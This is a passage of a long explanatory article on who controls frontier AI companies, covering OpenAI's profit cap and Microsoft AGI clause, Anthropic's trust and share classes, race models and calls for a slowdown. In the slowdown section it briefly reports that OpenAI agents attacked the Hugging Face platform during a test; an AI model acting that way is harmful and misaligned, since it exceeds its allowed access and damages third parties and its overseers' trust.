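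Whether Anthropic's founders sell their shares may provide another clue once their lock-up begins to ease, about six months after the listing. A founder who expected the company to build powerful AI within a year or two, and to profit from it, would have a reason to hold on to their shares. Selling would be harder to interpret, because the founders have made charitable pledges and anyone with so much money in one company might reasonably want to spread the risk.

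## Who would control AGI, and who would profit, under the companies' charters and contracts?

An ordinary share has no limit on what it can earn. If one company built AGI and took over much of the world's paid intellectual work, its shareholders would collect the profits, and whoever appointed its directors could decide who used the technology and for what. OpenAI and Anthropic promised that AGI would benefit everyone, while raising money from investors who wanted as much of the gain as they could get. OpenAI limited what investors could earn, then removed the limit when it needed more money. Anthropic doesn't limit investors' earnings, and relies on a trust and its founders to protect its mission when the mission conflicts with profit.

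### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began as a nonprofit that would develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its directors choose their own successors, so no donor or investor can vote them out (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*).

In 2019 OpenAI's board moved the staff and the business into the for-profit company with capped returns, so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and expected to set lower caps for later investors. At the 100-times cap, someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get any profit above that.

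Few venture investments return 100 times the money put in, so the cap cost investors little unless OpenAI succeeded on an extraordinary scale. The press reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would turn a cap of 100 times into about 250 times after five years. But by October 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, so the earliest investors had good reason to care about the cap.

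### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

Microsoft's investment also gave it a licence to use OpenAI's technology. OpenAI excluded AGI from the licence and let the nonprofit's board decide when the company had built AGI. This clause prevented a single large company from gaining rights to AGI by investing early, but it also gave OpenAI a reason to announce AGI as soon as possible and Microsoft a reason to disagree. OpenAI's charter included no way to measure AGI, so it could not settle such a dispute.

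In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a financial definition of AGI in 2023. OpenAI would have AGI once it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Under this definition, an ordinary chatbot might count as AGI if it were popular enough, and a system more capable than any person might not count if competition kept prices low. The definition also suited Microsoft, which would keep its access to OpenAI's technology until it could generate that much profit.

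OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms in October 2025. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had built AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI, so a declaration would no longer end those rights. If the panel confirmed AGI, Microsoft would still lose its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its access to OpenAI's research methods if that had not already expired in 2030. The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel or what test it would use.

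OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, up to a total cap, so declaring AGI would no longer let OpenAI stop paying. Within seven years, the clause that would have kept AGI from Microsoft had lost most of its effect.

### OpenAI's board crisis

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft owned 49% of the for-profit company but had no vote on the decision, and heard about it only minutes before the announcement.

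Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". OpenAI had warned its investors in writing that its duty to the mission took precedence over making a profit.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and on 22 November the board reinstated him. Every director except Adam D'Angelo left the board, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to its meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

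Fried and Reiter think the directors damaged their own cause. The directors lost their jobs, Altman stayed, and Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter compare this with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000 after agreeing that independent directors could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end sales in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed, and then gave the Israeli licensee the right to sell the ice cream there permanently.

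There are only two cases, and the OpenAI one has other explanations. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the directors may have had reasons besides safety for dismissing Altman. The directors had also barely explained their decision to the staff. Directors who presented good evidence and prepared employees might have succeeded under the same rules.

Still, Sutskever and Murati, who lived through the crisis, did not copy the structure at their new companies. Gioino (2026) notes in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that neither gave an independent body power over investors.

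### How OpenAI removed the cap

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to remove the profit cap and end the nonprofit's control. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had made new funding conditional on removing the cap. The nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and operates in California, and the attorneys general of those states, who oversee charities, could have blocked the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control.

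OpenAI completed the change that October. The business became a public benefit corporation without a cap, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general set conditions, including these:

- The foundation appoints every director of the company. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of them in a year, but only with two-thirds of their votes, and the foundation chooses the replacements.
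- On questions of safety and security, directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management.

At that point the foundation owned 26% of the company, Microsoft 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. The foundation held a stake worth about $130 billion and will receive more shares if OpenAI's valuation reaches a certain level.

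Whether the foundation gained or lost depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose the caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion in total. OpenAI has not published the real figure. Ignoring the extra shares and any dilution, the foundation would receive:

| Total profits paid out | With the cap | With a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
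| $1 trillion | nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example, the foundation is better off with shares if total profits stay below about $1.35 trillion, and worse off above that. The foundation now gets more if OpenAI becomes an extremely successful software company, but much less if AGI makes OpenAI richer than any company in history, which is the case the cap was meant for. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* calls the deal "an enormous loss on the profit caps", but a win on governance compared with the earlier plan.

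OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits while it was still spending more than it earned, so no investor ever gave up any profit under the cap. The cap was easy to promise when the profits might never exist, but once they looked likely, new investors wanted them and OpenAI needed their money.

The foundation kept control because two state governments insisted on it, but that control may be weaker than it looks. All but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so most of them are checking their own decisions. Fried told Gioino he has the opposite worry, that future directors could endanger investors as the 2023 board did, because the new rules hardly constrain them.

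The new structure may also change again. In May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Elon Musk, who had sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its founding agreement. But Fried said that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to revise the 2025 terms.

### Anthropic's trust and its five classes of shares

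Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law gives them little guidance on how to weigh these. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how the directors balance them, so the people the purpose is meant to benefit cannot sue unless they also own enough shares.

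Anthropic therefore also relies on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023. The trust is meant to have five members with no financial interest in the company. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, and its members include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank. The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can replace those four directors with people who would.

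In its S-1, Anthropic divides votes and profits among five classes of shares. The table draws on NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and thezvi.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, together 49.9% of ordinary votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly Google, Amazon and the Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
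| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | The seven founders, through Founder LLC | 50.1% of ordinary votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain matters | No |

Anthropic's single Class F share keeps 50.1% of the ordinary votes however many Class A shares the company issues. The seven founders each have one vote on how to use it. Based on the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, they own about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly 9% of the company. Four founders who together own about 5% can therefore outvote all the other Class A shareholders combined.

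The founders lose this power gradually. A founder must leave Founder LLC after quitting or selling too many shares, and the others can remove one for serious cause. When no more than two founders or their successors remain, the Class F share begins to expire. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so a hostile buyer could not replace them all at once.

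Amazon cannot use its Class N shares to influence Anthropic, but the next owner could, because Class N shares held by Amazon or Google generally become voting Class A shares when sold to an unrelated buyer. Even then, all Class A shareholders together would have only 49.9% of the vote.

Anthropic's main formal way of sharing its profits with the public is its charitable fund, the Public Benefit Fund. The fund's 5% stake in the company was worth about $75 billion at the listing price. The stake is much smaller than the 26% OpenAI's foundation received, and it carries no ordinary votes. Apart from this fund and voluntary gifts such as the founders' pledges, the financial gains from AGI would belong to Anthropic's shareholders, with no upper limit.

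### Can anyone overrule the trust?

After Altman's dismissal, investors and customers asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, then its general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. One reason was that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes this as a safeguard for shareholders and says the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful.

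Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and consider it the best feature of Anthropic's design, because trustees who know that investors can remove them should avoid extreme decisions. But the same threat could stop trustees from doing their job. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Its author later obtained the company's charter, which gave the voting thresholds, and wrote in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the concerns still stood in some form.

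As thezvi reads the S-1, the founders now seem able to overrule the trust if the employees vote with them. If the trust decided that Anthropic was taking too many risks and appointed directors who would replace Dario Amodei, he and the other founders could ask the employees to side with them against the trust. OpenAI's staff won a similar dispute in 2023 by threatening to leave, but Anthropic's staff would also have formal votes.

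Fried and Reiter, writing before Anthropic published these details, argued that investors would restrain the trustees. If thezvi is right, the people best placed to do so include the executives whom the trustees are supposed to oversee. Employees might still support the trust, especially if many of them shared the trustees' worries, and then the founders could not rely on winning.

The trust may also be less focused on safety than its purpose suggests. thezvi thinks it looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Anthropic says it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees named in the press come mainly from the last three fields.

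### Meta, SpaceX and Google

Many technology companies give their founders extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta's shares but has roughly 60% of the votes. SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Musk, according to The Straits Times. At either company, one man would decide any disagreement over how to use AGI, and neither has a body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation to appoint most of the directors.

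Anthropic's founders must at least persuade one another, since four of the seven could outvote Dario Amodei. But they have worked together for years, two are siblings, and all left OpenAI to found the company, so they may not disagree often enough to restrain one another.

Google's history with DeepMind shows how little bargaining power a laboratory has once it has been sold. DeepMind's founders secured the promise of an ethics board, then spent years asking for a legal structure that would make the laboratory more independent. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. Google owned all the shares, funded the laboratory and had no legal duty to agree.

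### Have these structures cost any company revenue?

Anthropic warns in its S-1 that its structure could lead to decisions that reduce the value of its shares. As examples of commercial restraint, it cites its decisions to limit access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and to use its compute for research and safety instead of building image or video generators.

Neither example shows that the structure itself cost Anthropic much. Leaving out image generation may have been good business, since compute was scarce and most of the company's revenue came from elsewhere. Limiting access to Mythos Preview could have cost more, but press accounts of the filing give no figure. An ordinary company could have made both choices, since courts usually let directors give up some profit for other reasons. The press accounts also don't mention any case in which the trust had to overrule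 managers.

Axios suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation arguably mattered during its dispute with the Pentagon, and might lead some investors to pay less for its shares. There was little sign of this at the listing, when orders far exceeded the shares on sale. Investors may have trusted the founders' judgement, or doubted that the company would ever give up much money for its mission.

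OpenAI's board came closest to sacrificing a business for a mission, but it backed down within five days. The profit cap would have cost investors a great deal if OpenAI had built AGI, but OpenAI dropped the cap before then. So far, these cases give little reason to think that a charter alone will make a company turn down large sums.

### Does founder control protect the mission?

Supporters of founder control can point out that shareholders usually want more revenue sooner. If an ordinary company's shares fell as Anthropic's did after its listing, a hedge fund could buy a large stake, blame the fall on excessive caution and campaign to replace the directors. At Anthropic, the fund would lose any ordinary vote that the founders opposed, and it could not replace the trust's directors. Shareholders therefore cannot easily stop the founders from delaying a dangerous model.

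The same votes protect founders who are careless or greedy. Shareholders sometimes raise problems that managers would rather ignore. At Meta, activist investors spent years trying to raise children's safety at annual meetings. The company resisted, and Zuckerberg's votes meant that he never had to give way to them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue.

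Anthropic has also given up some outside checks that listed companies usually have. Because the trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, Nasdaq treats the company as a "controlled company" and does not require an independent nominating committee. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on the committee. Two attorneys general supervise OpenAI's foundation and have already changed the company's plans once. Anthropic has no equivalent supervision because it was never a charity.

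Founder control therefore makes the mission safer from shareholders but more dependent on the founders. This would work well if the founders kept their present aims and judged the risks well, but the charter does little to help if they don't. Even careful founders can control only their own company, and Fried and Reiter point out that when a company with a strong mission turns down a profitable opportunity, rivals without such a mission will rush to take it.

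## Why do companies keep racing when their leaders ask for a slowdown?

AI executives usually say that a company slowing down alone would lose ground to its rivals, who would build the dangerous models anyway. Game theory supports this explanation if the leading company gains a great deal from being ahead. It also shows that a company could sincerely ask everyone to slow down and still have good reason to keep racing until the others stop.

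### What the companies promised

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, while OpenAI argued that no single laboratory should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). After employees of several companies published an open letter on the pace of AI development in July, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

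Amodei went further in September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test that summer. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to 12 months. He asked companies to leave enough time to make each model safe, not to stop training models. The table shows his plan and what the two companies committed to in September, based on Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

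| Step | Who has to act | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with the same access as employees | Each company | Anthropic adopted this alone, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government help | Only if others take part |
| Agreement with authoritarian countries | Governments | Outside the companies' power |

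Neither company promised to slow down on its own. According to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, Anthropic released what it called its best and most powerful model ten days after the essay. OpenAI held back a new model at the end of September after poor safety test results, but thezvi still expected its successors a month later. Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did this could still use the withheld model to build the next one.

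Anthropic's S-1 gives commercial reasons for continuing. New models bring in customers and revenue, so the company says it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to compete, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. As thezvi reads the filing, Anthropic's central plan is to have AI develop better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. But the company also warns that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, CBS News reports. Anthropic is therefore asking investors to fund the process that Amodei cited as a reason to slow down.

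### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. Each team draws a capability, c, at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins and builds the first AI. The AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

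A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins and its AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, μ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with safety of 0.8. If one cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning instead of losing is worth about 0.8 to it, so it gains about 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it 0.005. The cut is worth making, and the other team has the same reason to cut. They stop when the gain equals the cost:

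s × e / μ = 1/2, so s = μ / 2e = 0.5

By cutting safety, the teams end up with a 50% risk of disaster but gain no advantage, since each would have had the same even chance of winning with complete safety.

The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, with μ still at 1. It gives the probability of a disaster.

| Teams and hostility | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
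|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In these cases, adding teams raises the risk. When no team knows how capable any of the teams are, each of five teams has only a one in five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. Less hostility between teams reduces the risk because losing to a rival matters less.

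More surprisingly, knowledge of rivals' capabilities also raises the risk. If every team knows all the capabilities, the leader must cut its safety to its lead divided by e, the point at which the second team no longer wants to overtake it. A leader 0.2 ahead of a fully hostile rival (e = 1) can therefore keep its safety no higher than 0.2, which leaves an 80% risk of disaster.

Adding teams can make the race less dangerous. The risk is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five if capability matters much more than cutting corners (μ = 5), each team knows only its own capability, and e is 0.5. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

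The model is too simple for these percentages to serve as forecasts, since it assumes a single race with one winner and teams that cannot make agreements. But it shows why the growing number of laboratories could be a problem, and why it matters if, as Coxon said, Anthropic's staff are too afraid of OpenAI. Companies can also use public test scores to judge roughly how close their rivals are, and in the model this knowledge usually makes teams less careful.

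The model also leaves out money, because its teams cannot buy capability. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. Subsidising a developer that was much more concerned about safety than its rivals usually reduced the risk for everyone, but subsidising one that was only somewhat more concerned often increased it. If this holds in practice, paying for Anthropic's chips probably makes the world safer only if Anthropic is much more concerned about safety than its competitors.

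### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) analyses the choice between developing AI responsibly and cutting corners. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield wrote it while all three worked at OpenAI. The paper uses letters for the payoffs, so the numbers below are only illustrations. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the other does:

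| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together, although each could leave to catch a hare alone. Here, racing past a rival that has slowed down brings only 2 instead of 4:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

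In the stag hunt with these numbers, company A wants to slow down as long as it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Evaluators who could see B's training runs and confirm that it had slowed might therefore be enough to stop the race.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same evaluators would only tell A that it could safely overtake B. If B slowed down, A would get 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down too, so the companies would also need a penalty of more than 1 for racing. They would still need verification, because nobody can punish a breach without detecting it.

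Repeated rounds can deter cheating without a formal penalty. If A breaks an agreement and B responds by racing from then on, A gains 1 once and loses 2 in every later round. Askell and colleagues point out that this threat of retaliation makes a repeated prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. But they warn that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single round. A company that expected to be far ahead before anyone could retaliate would have little reason to keep its word.

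The companies' statements don't show which game they are playing, because a company in either game would like everyone to slow down. OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators is a small sign that the companies will copy each other's precautions, but letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. Better evidence would be a company delaying an important model after confirming that its main rival had delayed one too.

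Real agreements are also harder to judge than these tables suggest. Companies can be careful to different degrees, and they may disagree about whether a delay counts as slowing down. Outsiders can see a large data centre, but it's harder to tell what its chips are doing. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the scale of this equipment complicates monitoring.

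### Does the winner take everything?

A company gains a lot from overtaking a careful rival only if it can keep its lead. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies which enter a market later often do better than the first one. Later entrants can learn from the first company's research and mistakes, and they know more about what customers want. The race may also never end, in which case companies would keep spending just to stay near the front.

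So far no company has held a secure lead, and in late October thezvi thought OpenAI's next models might end Anthropic's latest lead. Anthropic had fallen behind over the summer, but its revenue still grew by about 45% in the third quarter, so customers evidently don't all move to whichever company has the best model.

Models that anyone can download also limit how long a lead lasts. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months on average, though the gap may have changed in the year since. Reflection's Beam 1.0 was still far behind the leading models in October 2026, but one laboratory's first release is weak evidence about the best open models.

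Even if two companies pull away from the rest, they still have a strong reason to race as long as each can overtake the other. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. Anthropic told investors much the same about the leading companies in 2023.

Automated research could change this. Suppose Anthropic's models doubled the speed of its research, and OpenAI reached the same point three months later. In those three months, Anthropic would do six months' work at the old pace, so its models would pull further ahead in ability. But OpenAI would still be only three months behind in time once its own research had doubled in speed.

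For the lead to become permanent, Anthropic would have to stop OpenAI from following the same path. It might keep its best models private so nobody could copy them, or use its profits to buy chips that OpenAI needed. Askell and colleagues also think that if a sudden leap put one company years ahead of the rest, ordinary market pressure and the threat of lawsuits would do little to keep it careful.

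The evidence so far is against a winner-takes-all outcome, but it comes from a period when people still did much of the research. A company may also race because it believes the next lead will be permanent, even if earlier ones were not. Anthropic's warning that it could lose to rivals if it fails to automate its research suggests that it takes the possibility of a lasting lead seriously.

### The antitrust obstacle

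Each company can legally slow down on its own, but American companies may break antitrust law if they agree with each other to do so. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would wait longer for better products, and a court could see the deal as an agreement to limit competition. People who lose money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

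Companies that agree to slow down for safety may still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding among engineers protected public safety. Courts and regulators also have good reason to distrust agreements to slow technology. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. AI companies allowed to coordinate could likewise agree to delay expensive safety measures.

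Some parts of Amodei's plan carry more legal risk than others. A company can admit evaluators without consulting its rivals, and competitors can often agree on common safety tests. Agreements to limit the rate of progress are the riskiest. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

The companies can jointly ask the government for regulation without breaking antitrust law, and Congress could exempt a particular agreement from that law. Antitrust law therefore helps explain why they have appealed to governments instead of agreeing among themselves to slow down, but not why none of them has slowed down alone.

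### Liability and regulation

Drug companies also gain from being first, but they do not usually abandon safety tests to get ahead. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers penalize them for dangerous products. AI companies may face less of this pressure, because customers cannot easily judge how safe a model is and many victims of an accident would not be customers.

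Liability works poorly for the largest risks, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a model had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, for an expected harm of $100 billion. If the company were worth $1.5 trillion, its shareholders could lose no more than that, so their expected loss would be $15 billion. They would have no financial reason to approve a $20 billion precaution that removed the risk, even though it would prevent expected harm to the public of five times its cost.

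Regulation can require the precaution instead. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei calls rules for all leading US companies the most effective way to slow the pace, because they would also bind companies that refuse to cooperate. He set out principles for such legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Legislation takes time, though, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello.

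The American nuclear industry combines its own rules with government power. Operators inspect one another through an industry body, which has an agreement with a regulator that can punish them. The chemical industry set up a scheme without that backing, and Askell and colleagues report that it is generally considered less successful. Their comparison suggests that AI companies' evaluators would achieve more if a regulator could act on their findings.

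It would also help if the companies did not pay the evaluators. The American Conservative says Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Such a contract would give an evaluator a reason to avoid upsetting its client.

A US slowdown currently lacks the president's support. Donald Trump rejected the proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto.

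### Rivalry with China

Even if American companies all followed a common rule, they could still fear competition from Chinese laboratories. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. Anthropic wants stricter limits on China's access to advanced chips, and measures to stop Chinese laboratories from training models on the output of American models. It hopes these steps will give democracies a "commanding lead by 2028" and prevent a close race.

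Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model gives this argument some support, because a leader can take more safety precautions when it is further ahead of a rival whose progress it can see. But hostility also raises the risk in their model, and trying to hold China back may increase hostility. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto.

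The size of the American lead over China also limits how long the United States could wait. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. If Chinese laboratories were only a few months behind, American companies could not wait that long and stay ahead unless China slowed down too or the restrictions held it back. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for this to matter. If he is right, the United States can slow down first without losing its lead.

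### The cost of slowing down

If AI will cure diseases, delaying it will lead to deaths that it could have prevented. Amodei, who hopes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also thinks refusing to build AI would mean either losing such benefits or leaving the technology to authoritarian governments.

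Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, weighed the economic benefits of AI against the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In one example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should use AI for about 40 years and accept roughly a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds less than the one before, society should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4%. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI helps them live longer.

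His answers depend heavily on how much people value being richer, and the society he describes makes a single decision and has no rivals. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider many firms in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) and find that firms adopt a dangerous technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage it causes. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because it needs time to learn about the dangers.

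### Do calls to slow down serve the leaders?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and he doubts that the industry should police itself. *The American Conservative* argues that regulation would create a cartel, because large companies can afford compliance more easily than new ones.

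Anthropic could gain from such a cartel, because most of its compute goes to research rather than to serving customers. If all the leading companies agreed to train new models less often, each could save on research without losing customers to the others. Anthropic's take-or-pay contracts would reduce its savings at first, but the company could use the spare chips to serve more customers.

The companies' self-interest doesn't show whether they are sincere, because companies that are behind also have something to gain. Musk could hope to catch up while Anthropic and OpenAI waited. A company that only wanted to protect its lead would also take a risk by proposing limits on the most capable models, since those limits would affect it first.

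A rule's details would show more clearly whom it helps. A limit on only the few most expensive training runs would mainly restrain the leading companies. Requiring every developer to pay for the same costly inspections would most hurt new companies and people who release open models, and could leave Anthropic and OpenAI with fewer competitors.

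## How has private money changed what AI researchers study and publish?

AI companies have drawn research towards large neural networks and subjects close to their products. Since about 2023, the leading American companies have revealed less about how their best models work. The evidence for this secrecy is stronger than the evidence that money narrowed the choice of topics, because many researchers would probably have turned to language models anyway once they became so useful.

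### Has AI research become narrower?

In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos looked for AI papers among 1.84 million articles on arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. They used a program to sort the papers into more than 550 topics by the words in their abstracts, and measured how varied the field was each year.

One of their measures, the Rao-Stirling index, takes each pair of topics and multiplies their shares of all research by the distance between them. Two topics are close if the same papers often cover both. In a field of two topics at a distance of 1, with half the research on each, the index is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If one topic takes 90% of the research, the index falls to 0.18. If the split stays even but the distance is only 0.2, the index falls to 0.1.

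By this measure, AI research became much more varied after 2012, as deep learning spread to new uses, and then stopped diversifying in 2017. A measure that doesn't account for how much research each topic receives levelled off at a different time.

Klinger and colleagues also compared random samples of 1,000 papers involving companies with equally large samples of papers that did not. The company papers were less varied on all nine versions of the study's measures. Companies did relatively more work on product recommendations, advertising and graphics chips, while universities did more on medical scans, epidemics, law and ethics. Universities also did relatively more on self-driving cars, even though that topic has an obvious market.

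Companies took part in a minority of the papers but may have influenced many others. Papers involving a company received about twice as many citations as the rest, even after adjusting for their topics and age. About 60% of the company papers also involved a university. Some of the most prestigious American universities, including Stanford and MIT, also studied an unusually narrow range of topics, although the estimates for single institutions are very uncertain. These universities may have copied the companies they worked with, or companies may have chosen partners who already shared their interests. The study is descriptive, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

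*Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) also describes a narrowing of AI research, especially in company research and joint projects, but it cites Klinger and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

Language models have spread quickly through AI research. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword. In 2025, 3,720 did, almost a fifth of that year's papers. The conferences also grew so much that the number of papers on everything else nearly doubled over those three years. Research became more concentrated, but most other subjects did not disappear.

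Some research topics that seem to have declined may just have changed names. At ACL, the main conference on language processing, the number of papers on machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been flat since 2022. Language models can also translate, so some translation work may now be counted as research on language models.

Khanbayov and Kurban do not claim that money caused these changes. The number of papers on diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, rose almost as abruptly, from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the 2020 paper that set off much of this work. A new topic can attract many researchers without a company starting it, although commercial success probably attracts more.

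### Who can afford the largest models?

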